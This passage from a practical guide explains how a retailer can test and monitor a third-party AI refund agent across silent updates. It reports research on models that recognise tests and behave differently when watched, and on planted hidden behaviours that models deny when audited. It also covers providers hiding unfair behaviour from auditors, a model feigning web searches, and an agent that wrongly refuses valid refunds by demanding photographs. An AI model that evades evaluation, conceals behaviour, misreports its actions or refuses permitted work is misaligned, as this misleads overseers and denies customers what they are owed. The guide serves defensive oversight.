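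The researchers also tested less hostile situations, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But choosing an answer from a list is much simpler than handling a refund over several steps.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in this method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they applied it to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They show mathematically that this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of request that appears in real use, such as the gift card requests above. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its failures are easier to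 forecast, which only someone who controls the model can do.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways. Angell and colleagues addressed this limitation by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results.

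The retailer can't calculate either kind of probability, because the provider's chat window shows only the finished reply. It would have to estimate them by running each request many times and counting the failures. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would cost about $6,000, and a request that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a 90% chance of showing no failures. If the retailer instead ran 100,000 different requests once each and saw no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, without any extrapolation. Forecasting therefore offers little to an integrator without access to probabilities.

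### Failures to prevent with limits

When a failure is too rare to test for and too serious to accept, the retailer should make it impossible wherever its own systems have the information to do so. The payment system can reject any refund above $200 that lacks an employee's approval, and any refund to a card that the customer didn't use for the order. The order system can return only the signed-in customer's records, so the agent never receives another customer's address. These limits stay in place however the provider changes the agent.

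The cap should apply to the total refunded on an order, or two refunds of $130 would get past it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its check but the steps together break the policy. A separate daily cap on refunds would limit the loss from unforeseen faults.

Some rules depend on what the customer said. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents without safeguards broke the policy in 9.7% of simulated customer-service conversations, according to an AI judge. The forbidden calls included 268 that acted on something the customer didn't own, which a program can check against the records. They also included 338 that made changes the customer hadn't confirmed, though the two groups may overlap. As *TACT-Bench* (2026) points out, a program that sees only the calls and the database can't enforce conditions that exist only in the conversation. The retailer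 could get around this by adding a confirmation button to its website, but it still needs tests for mistakes that no simple rule can catch, such as refusing a valid refund or believing a false story about a broken kettle.

Limits can also block legitimate work. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), the strictest rules prevented 68% of violations but cut the share of completed tasks from 36% to 7%. *NOMOS* (2026) replayed stored runs to check its rules and found that one rule would have blocked five of the six flight bookings in runs that had passed. The retailer can replay its baseline traces the same way before turning on a new limit.

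A refund cap is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same payment, so a few payment calls just below, at and above $200 are enough to test it. The retailer should log every payment the cap blocks. Each blocked payment is a failure by the agent that cost the retailer nothing, and the log covers every real request, including kinds nobody thought to test.

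## Behaviour that the tests never bring out

A cap on refunds works on every request, but a test battery covers only the situations that somebody wrote into it. Suppose the refund agent passes all 100 cases before an update and all 100 after it. The retailer would like to conclude that its customers are still dealing with the same agent, but that doesn't follow:

1. Any battery is finite, so it covers some situations and leaves out others.
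2. Two agents can act identically in every situation the battery covers and differently in one that it leaves out.
3. Two such agents would get identical results.
4. Identical results therefore don't show that the agents are identical.

An agent that mishandles only gift-card refunds, like the one in the previous section, would get the same score as a sound agent on any set of tests without gift-card refunds. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a deliberate version, in which a platform shows an auditor one model and then switches to another that gives the same outputs on every audit question, so repeating those questions would not reveal the switch.

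Real agents mostly don't differ in arbitrary ways. An agent that handles kettles correctly will almost certainly handle toasters correctly too. Without assumptions like that, you couldn't use test results to predict how an agent will handle the next customer. These assumptions are weakest where software switches from one behaviour to another, for example when a conversation gets too long or a session sits idle past a time limit.

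### The chance of reaching a fault

Suppose the refund agent has a fault like Claude Code's memory bug, which needed a session idle for over an hour. Let *q* be the share of tests that meet this condition and *r* the failure rate when they do. A single run then reveals the fault with probability *qr*, and *n* independent runs reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

If the agent fails in half of the idle sessions (*r* = 50%), the chances are:

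| Share of tests with an hour's pause (*q*) | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 95% | almost 100% |

A simulated customer replies within seconds, so the retailer is in the top row unless it adds a pause. The rule of three doesn't help, because its bound applies only to requests like those in the tests.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies conditions that are rare in tests but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads. If the tests never include the condition, more runs don't improve the estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 10% of real conversations go idle for an hour and half of those fail, which is 5% of all conversations, but no test conversation goes idle that long. The test results would be the same with or without this fault, so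 any single estimate of the failure rate must be off by at least 2.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Srivastava also proves that choosing each test based on earlier answers hardly helps if the condition is arbitrary, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions someone could build a condition that no practical amount of testing would find. Both results concern worst cases. An hour's idleness isn't an arbitrary condition, and a tester who knows how harnesses handle memory might guess it. Five runs, each with an hour's pause, cost about 30 cents and have a 97% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in half of such runs.

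### Conditions nobody thought to test

Some of the gaps come from the retailer's precautions. It creates a new account for every run, so the tests never include a customer about whom the harness has already stored information. It also restores the copied systems each time, so no test begins with a refund stuck from the day before. These precautions make the results easier to compare, but they leave out things that happen to real customers every day.

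Ordinary tests can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. The first used prompts that had caused trouble before, as many test suites do. The second took real conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, and the second did so 92% of the time.

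Replaying conversations also greatly underestimated one behaviour. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live service, rather than to the choice of conversations. The retailer could have the same problem if its copied order system responds differently from the original.

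### Agents that recognise a test

A test that meets the right condition can still mislead if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. Models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

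Williams and colleagues found an even wider gap. In every group of ordinary tests, a copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs as tests, but it classified only 5.38% of real conversations that way. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

Both studies asked the model directly, but a model at work may not consider whether it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' visible reasoning for remarks about being in a test and found extremely few. That count is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that showed signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In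 June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always say so.

It is much less certain whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but poured the liquid because the operator had told it to.

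*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of a test had little causal effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect varies between models in size and direction. The refund agent might follow the rules more carefully in a test, or less carefully because no real money moves.

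*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Test recognition distorts a comparison less if both versions recognise the tests equally often. But newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so an update could raise the refund agent's pass rate without improving how it treats customers. *The Evaluation Differential* raises a similar doubt about training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation.

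The retailer can at least check how easily its tests can be told apart from real conversations. It takes 100 transcripts of each, removes the personal details, and has a strong model sort them. Li and colleagues found that the writing style of the model behind a transcript biases this judgement, but here the same agent produced both sets. With 100 of each, guessing would rarely give an AUC above about 0.58. A higher score means that the tests differ recognisably from real conversations, perhaps because the spelling is perfect or the customer supplies every detail in the first message. A low score is reassuring only if the sorting model answers honestly and can detect tests as well as the agent can.

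### Providers that treat test traffic differently

A provider that recognises test accounts could send them to a better model or give the agent different instructions for them, even if the agent itself doesn't recognise the test. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that an audit through an interface the provider controls shows only that the interface complies, not that the service behind it does.

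Most of the measured evidence concerns companies that resell access to models. *KBF* (2026) cites studies that found resellers misstating which model they served, and warns that a reseller can pass recognisable probes to the genuine model, so probes should look ordinary. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers resellers that substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. Substitution is hardest to detect when it affects a small share of requests, because most answers still come from the genuine model. Suppose 5% of refund requests went to a model that fails 30% of the time, while the genuine model fails 10% of the time. The overall pass rate would fall from 90% to 89%, and the retailer would need about 14,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

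A provider that knows the test questions needs to change very few answers to hide unfair behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a fairness audit with 400 questions, split evenly between two groups of people. The provider can hide one percentage point of excess disparity between the groups by altering only two answers. By the paper's formula, an auditor who checked 50 of the answers against another source would catch this at most 22% of the time.

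Test accounts can get different treatment for innocent reasons, so none of this shows that providers of agents cheat on their customers' tests, though the refund agent's provider would have a motive if its fee depended on the results. The provider may release an update to a tenth of its accounts first, or its fraud filter may flag a refund request from a day-old account. Which model answers can also depend on what the customer writes. For example, according to a Hacker News commenter's summary of the system card Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 detects a restricted request in biology or cybersecurity.

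### How often auditors find planted behaviour

A determined auditor might still find a behaviour that an agent's ordinary tests missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring one country's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

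With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, also using only the models' outputs. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and the investigator read all the answers. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse than these three, and one reduced success to 22.3%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

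One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and tools that used the model's internal activity didn't help. But a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation led the investigator to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

The refund agent's chat window doesn't allow that, because the tool needs control over the raw text the model receives. Even the investigator with ordinary chat could write its own system prompts, which the retailer can't do. But the retailer has written rules and can check its payment records, while the investigator started with no idea what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop unintentionally. Lamerton and Roger (2026),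 in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that output-only audits rarely detected a harmful behaviour that small models showed only under narrow conditions.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. One reason they give is that a finite number of queries can show that failures exist but can't guarantee their absence without further assumptions. They add that the choice of queries biases the results, and that a developer who knows the queries can fix the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't distinguish the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it, or trace a failure to its cause.

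Testers can have two kinds of deeper access. White-box access lets them see the model's weights and internal activity, so they can run stronger attacks and directly study how the model works. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

The best tools in AuditBench used only outputs, which seems to count against the value of further access, but AuditBench measured how well one AI investigator used particular tools. In one case, a tool that reads internal activity pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the planted behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have used that evidence. AuditBench also didn't test access to documentation or code, which is probably what the retailer could use most.

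An integrator can reply that it is checking whether the agent does its job, not auditing a model, so it needs to see what the agent does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this view some support. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A test of the whole product that included an hour's pause could have revealed a bug in Claude Code's memory handling that inspecting the weights would not have.

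The reply is correct when the tests resemble real requests, failures are frequent enough to appear in a few hundred runs, and the retailer's own records show the results. Most of the refund agent's work meets these conditions. If the agent pays valid refunds and declines late ones, the retailer doesn't need to know how the model reached its decisions.

Testing with your own cases fails when the job includes situations that the tests leave out, because the claim that the agent does its job is then a prediction about untested cases. It also fails when the agent or the provider treats tests differently from real use, because the results then show only what test customers receive. It doesn't cover leaks from the provider's machines either, which the retailer's logs don't record. Casper and colleagues are right about these cases, and running the same tests more often won't help.

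### Reaching more of what customers do

Replaying real requests is the most direct way to close gaps in coverage. Williams and colleagues kept the start of each old conversation, including the old model's replies, and regenerated only the next reply. The retailer can't insert old replies into the provider's chat window, but it can send the customer's first message, unchanged except for personal details, and let the simulated customer continue. It also has to recreate the customer's order as it stood that day and keep the original pauses, because without them *q* for idle sessions goes back to zero.

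Replays also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in three ways, and on each measure the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. For coding agents, realism depended heavily on the simulated tools. When a judge model compared real and simulated runs, it at first picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the runs apart. The retailer's copied systems and call logs can make simulated tools more realistic in much the same way.

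Other people's conversations are a poor guide to how an agent will fail. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. Their forecasts of failure rates were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates. For the six kinds of failure that matter most for agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The retailer's own chats are much closer to its customers' requests, but they contain only what customers have already done.

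Varying the accounts and the timing tests conditions that rewording a request doesn't. The retailer might list ten yes-or-no conditions, such as a returning customer, a mobile phone, a weekend, an hour's pause and a second order in the same chat. Those make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can include every combination of settings for any two conditions, which software testers call pairwise testing. Repeating the six runs five times gives at least about a 97% chance of revealing a fault that needs two particular settings and then occurs half the time. The runs could still miss a fault that needs three settings. They should be kept separate from the fixed battery, because the extra variation would make versions harder to compare.

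Spreading the tests out also makes special treatment harder. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the questions before it has to answer any. Rotating the cases also helps, because a provider can't prepare answers to requests it hasn't seen. But rotation does little about conditions the tester forgot to include. If every new case is another short conversation with a new customer, the tests still don't cover long conversations or returning customers.

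Only live traffic avoids both test recognition and special treatment, because the customers are real. Each month the retailer could draw 200 of its 2,000 refund conversations at random and have an employee check them against the order and payment records. If 3% of conversations include an hour's pause and half of those go wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure, even if nobody has thought about pauses. At three minutes per conversation, the checks would take ten hours a month.

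Live sampling finds failures only after they have affected somebody, and only if the employee recognises them. It is also a poor way to detect updates. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The retailer should therefore use the live sample to find cases missing from the fixed battery, and the battery to compare versions.

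The retailer can also compare real conversations with tests directly. Suppose it replays each of the 200 sampled conversations through a test account. In 16 of them the real customer got a wrong result and the test customer a right one, and in four the reverse happened. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test account could be getting special treatment, the agent could be recognising the test, or the replay could have left something out, such as the customer's history with the shop. The retailer can add the missing history first and see whether the difference disappears.

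To address the remaining doubts, the retailer has to ask for more access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access without leaking a developer's secrets, including controlled interfaces, secure rooms at the developer's offices and confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest matches current best practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

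A retailer of household goods won't commission such an audit, and its provider, which rents the model, may have no access to the model's internals either. But the provider can share documentation of its own harness. The retailer should ask what happens to old messages in a long or idle session, what the agent remembers about returning customers, whether some accounts get updates earlier than others, and which requests go to a different model. From each answer, the retailer can identify a condition to test with a few runs.

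## What to do when the tests show a change

Suppose the retailer's daily chart raises an alarm because the 20 daily cases have been failing more often than they used to. The provider hasn't announced an update. Before choosing a response, the retailer should confirm the increase in failures on other cases, rule out faults in its own grader and systems, find out which behaviour has changed, and estimate the harm at real volumes.

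### Confirming the drop

The results that trigger an alarm tend to overstate the change. The chart signals when results are unusually bad, which is usually partly bad luck, so the same 20 cases will probably look somewhat better on a rerun. The best cases for measuring the change are the other 80 in the battery, because they played no part in the alarm and have ten baseline results each. Newly written cases would also avoid the bias, but they have no baseline, and the old agent may no longer be available to provide one.

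The retailer runs all 100 cases four times, which costs about $24. If the 80 cases pass 83% of the time, down from 90%, the 95% interval for the drop is about 3 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they hold steady instead, the alarm may have been false, or the change may affect only something the failing daily cases have in common.

The retailer then regrades some baseline traces to check whether the grader has drifted. It also compares its refund rules, copied systems and simulated customer with the versions it stored alongside the baseline. If the stand-in agent it built earlier to check the battery runs on an open model kept on the retailer's own computers, the retailer can rerun the tests on that agent. Nothing in the agent has changed, so if its pass rate has dropped too, the fault is in the tests or the copied systems.

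With those explanations ruled out, the retailer breaks the results down by type of case:

| Type of case | Baseline passes | Passes after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Valid refund, item arrived damaged | 184 of 200 (92%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Valid refund, any other reason | 276 of 300 (92%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Refusal | 264 of 300 (88%) | 105 of 120 (88%) |
| Referral to an employee | 176 of 200 (88%) | 71 of 80 (89%) |
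| All cases | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 332 of 400 (83%) |

Almost all of the drop comes from cases about damaged items. An employee who reads those traces can see that the agent now asks for a photograph of the damage and declines the refund if the customer doesn't send one, although the retailer's rules don't require photographs. New test cases are useful here because the rules determine the right answer without a baseline. If the agent also demands photographs in ten new damage claims, the problem isn't limited to the wording of the old ones.

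The battery's overall drop is a poor guide to the harm because damage claims make up a fifth of the battery but, let's say, only 15% of real requests. At 2,000 requests a month, that is 300 damage claims. The failure rate on them has risen by about 34 points, so roughly 100 more customers a month are being wrongly turned away, rather than the 140 you would get by applying the overall seven-point drop to all requests. Run-to-run variation alone means the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 130, and the true uncertainty is larger because only 20 test cases are standing in for every kind of damage claim. An employee can check the estimate by reading 50 recent claims from real customers. If the estimate is right, about 21 of them will have been mishandled, compared with about four before the change.

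### Narrowing down the cause from outside

Once the retailer knows which behaviour has changed, it can investigate cheaply by trying many conditions, changing one at a time and alternating between them during the same hours. Telling a 42% failure rate from an 8% one takes only about 21 runs under each condition, or about $1.30.

The retailer should start with the underlying model, if the provider discloses which one it uses. The retailer can't bring back the provider's old agent, but the model's developer may still offer the old model alongside the new one. If so, the retailer can run the damage claims through its stand-in agent, once with each model.

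Next, the retailer varies whatever it controls. If the provider exposes a reasoning-effort setting, the retailer tries the other levels. If the agent fetches the refund rules from the retailer, the retailer adds the sentence "Customers do not need to send a photograph." This may fix the fault, but a fix doesn't prove what caused it. Finally, the retailer sends the same claims from new and old accounts, and from its shops in different countries.

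| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The stand-in demands photographs with the new model but not with the old one | The model |
| The stand-in behaves correctly with both models | The provider's harness |
| Only long or idle conversations fail | Memory handling |
| Only some accounts or regions fail | A staged release, or different routing |
| Failures come and go with the time of day | Overloaded servers |

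Some of these clues can mislead. For example, the provider's system prompt may always have contained a line about asking for evidence, which the old model mostly didn't follow and the new model does. The stand-in doesn't have that line, so it would behave correctly with both models. The retailer would then blame the harness, even though the new model triggered the change. The comparison can also mislead if the provider reaches the model through another company's servers.

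### What only the provider can tell

From outside, the retailer can't read the system prompt or tell which of several simultaneous changes mattered, whether the provider meant to make the agent stricter, or whether the change is permanent. Even with full access, Anthropic needed more than a week to find the memory bug in Claude Code. The retailer should therefore send the provider a few failing traces with exact times and ask what changed, but it should start protecting its customers before it gets an answer.

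Many organisations have the same difficulty. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues collected practitioners' problems. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the statements by theme. They report over 250 attendees, though the figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. The quotations come from notes, and the literature review stopped at June 2025. The publication is therefore a good catalogue of what people found hard at that time, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

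One of its six categories, functionality monitoring, covers the retailer's task of checking that a system still works as intended. Here, the participants seemed more worried about how to measure than about what to measure. They asked whether anyone had established a baseline and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with.

Trusted methods were scarce in every category. Participants said monitoring lacked standards, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants also complained of poor visibility into models and other companies' applications. According to one paper in the review, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues document these gaps but don't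 propose ways to close them, so the retailer has no official procedure to follow.

Companies often disclose little even after serious incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. The exact model and version were disclosed for only 12% of the incidents, and a full account of the root cause for 24%.

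Manifold Security, which compiled the ledger, sells AI security and so benefits if disclosure looks inadequate. But the ledger leaves out incidents that nobody made public, so the actual situation could be worse. It also covers only harmful actions. Providers probably have even less reason to disclose ordinary drops in quality, such as a refund agent becoming too strict. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a scheme under which members would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

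### How much the provider's evidence proves

If the provider does send logs, the retailer has to decide how far to trust them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still have falsified it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent |
| 1 | Logs the provider controls | The provider |
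| 2 | Records whose digital fingerprint an outside party has witnessed | Anyone able to fabricate them before the fingerprint existed |
| 3 | Records made inside hardware that certifies what it ran | Nobody, if the hardware is sound |

They also grade who controls the auditor and how many components it shares with the system under audit. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

Shared components matter if the retailer uses AI models to read its traces. A reader from the same model family as the agent may also find it reasonable to ask for a photograph, and adding more such readers helps less than you might expect. If *n* readers tend to miss the same faults, with correlation *ρ* between their misses, they are worth only

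*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent readers. At *ρ* = 0.5, five readers are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. The retailer would do better to add an employee or a model from another family.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit, with a real audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is an illustration of their model, not a measurement, because it depends on values they assumed, such as a same-family auditor sharing 90% of its misses with the agent.

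A genuine record can also be incomplete. The provider might send a genuine log from one server when the fault was on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend stating in each important record whether the observation finished, what the record was drawn from and what it leaves out.

The provider can't alter the retailer's own payment records, but in a dispute it might suspect the retailer of doing so. The retailer can prevent this argument by lodging a fingerprint of its baseline with an outside party on the day it finishes recording. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises companies to build their baselines from their own systems' logs, because the vendor holds the agent's trace. The retailer needs to keep those logs long enough to investigate a breach that is reported late. The article mentions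 that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent's breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another, so a retailer that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had nothing left to check in either case.

### Choosing a response

The five main responses differ in what they require from the provider:

| Response | What it requires | Effect on the photograph problem | Main drawback |
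|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the update | Advance notice and a right to delay | Would have prevented it | Useless against a silent update |
| Return to a pinned version | A provider that still runs the old version | Ends it | The old version will eventually retire, and it lacks later fixes |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Control of the retailer's own systems | None, because the agent is withholding payments | Can block legitimate work |
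| Send cases to people | Staff, and a way to pick out the cases | Ends it for the claims they handle | Costs money every month |
| Switch provider | A suitable alternative | Ends it, but may bring other faults | Slow and expensive, and requires a new baseline |

The retailer's quickest option is to send damage claims to employees. It owns the website, so it can ask customers for their reason before the chat opens and direct anyone who selects "arrived damaged" to a person. It has no pinned version to go back to, and limiting the agent's payments can't make it approve a valid claim. If the agent had instead started paying refunds on day 35, narrowing its permissions would be the obvious choice, because the payment system has the delivery date and can reject late refunds.

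If an employee spends four minutes on each claim, at a cost of $2, handling all 300 claims costs $600 a month. Each wrong refusal costs the retailer about $40 in complaints, disputed card payments and lost business, so 100 of them cost about $4,000 a month.

| | The agent has really got worse | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Send damage claims to employees** | $600 a month | $600 a month |
| **Do nothing** | $4,000 a month | $0 |

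The retailer should act if the probability that the change is real exceeds 600/4,000, or 15%. After the 400 runs, the probability is far higher. By the same figures, a day's delay to run the full battery costs about $130 if the change is real, which is reasonable for a much clearer answer. Waiting 70 days for an explanation, the median wait in Manifold's ledger, would cost about $9,300.

Switching provider needs much stronger evidence. If switching costs $30,000 and the alternative is spending $600 a month on employees, it would take more than four years to pay for itself. Switching makes more sense after several regressions, or if the provider refuses to discuss them. These cost comparisons don't apply to forbidden actions. If the agent reveals one customer's address to another, the retailer should cut off its access to customer records the same day and investigate afterwards.

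Someone must have the authority to do that. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance when to refer an AI problem to lawyers, what evidence to preserve and when to suspend the system. It also advises them to rehearse the process. The retailer should also record why it chose its response. It can return damage claims to the agent once the agent again scores near 92% on the tests, including on some cases the retailer never showed the provider.

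### Contract terms that make testing possible

Several of these steps depend on the provider's cooperation, which the retailer has to secure in advance. The Legal 500 warns that a vendor may switch to a new model after the customer has approved the product, and that existing agreements may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change. The law firm Polsinelli recommends contract terms on notice of material changes, cooperation with investigations, audit rights and liability for errors that harm customers, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. A National Law Review article argues that a vendor shouldn't be able to market its agent as ready for business use while disclaiming responsibility for the agent's unauthorised actions.

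If the contract requires notice of material changes but lets the provider decide what is material, the provider may not report a one-line edit to the system prompt, even though that might be enough to make the agent demand photographs. The contract should therefore list the layers that require notice: the model, system prompt, tool definitions, memory handling, default settings and filters. Better still, the provider could return a version number for the whole agent with every conversation and change it whenever any layer changes. The retailer could then see in its own logs when the agent was updated.

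The contract should provide a period when both versions are available and let the retailer stay on the old version until that period ends. Thirty days is a reasonable length to ask for. By the earlier estimate, ruling out a five-point drop takes about 565 runs of each version, or $68 in total. The retailer could finish those runs within a few days, but it also needs time to read traces, report faults and test the provider's repairs.

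The retailer's yearly schedule comes to about 25,000 test conversations, slightly more than the 24,000 requests it gets from real customers. The provider will notice that much traffic and could treat it as abuse. The contract should permit this volume of automated testing and keep the test conversations out of training data. It shouldn't require the retailer to identify its test accounts, because the provider could then treat them differently.

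**Access to logs.** When the retailer names a conversation, the provider should supply the exact model ID, the system prompt version and the tool calls within a few working days. Both companies should agree in advance how to handle customers' personal data in those logs. Otherwise, the provider may cite privacy as a reason to withhold them.

The provider can promise only what its model developer allows, and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek handle version names differently. The retailer should ask the provider to use a fixed model ID instead of an alias, and to pass on any retirement date the developer announces. A developer's restrictions on benchmarking could also apply to the retailer through its provider, so the retailer should ask for written confirmation that its tests are allowed.

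A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get all four terms. A version number for the whole agent is probably the easiest for the provider to grant, and it would let the retailer date many updates that the provider doesn't announce.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main duties already in force under the European Union's AI Act, which was amended in July 2026, requires the retailer to test its agent after an update. A retailer covered by the Act is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, even though another company built the agent. Deployers and providers must both take measures to develop the AI literacy of the staff who operate these systems, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the other main duties. Since February 2025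 the Act has prohibited practices such as manipulative techniques and social scoring, and since 2 August 2026 people have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system.

The amendments postponed the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and creditworthiness checks, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* doesn't list refund decisions among its examples of high-risk uses, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. That could change if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers can pay in instalments, since this may involve assessing their credit.

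An update to a high-risk system can have legal consequences. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date, in which case the provider must meet them in full. Companies that rely on such a system therefore have another reason to want a record of when it changed.

US bank regulators have written more directly about models from outside vendors. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026, sound practice includes understanding a vendor's model, validating it, and monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The retailer is doing something close to this, but the guidance isn't enforceable. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and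 fast-changing, leaving banks to work out suitable controls for those systems through their own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of such AI.

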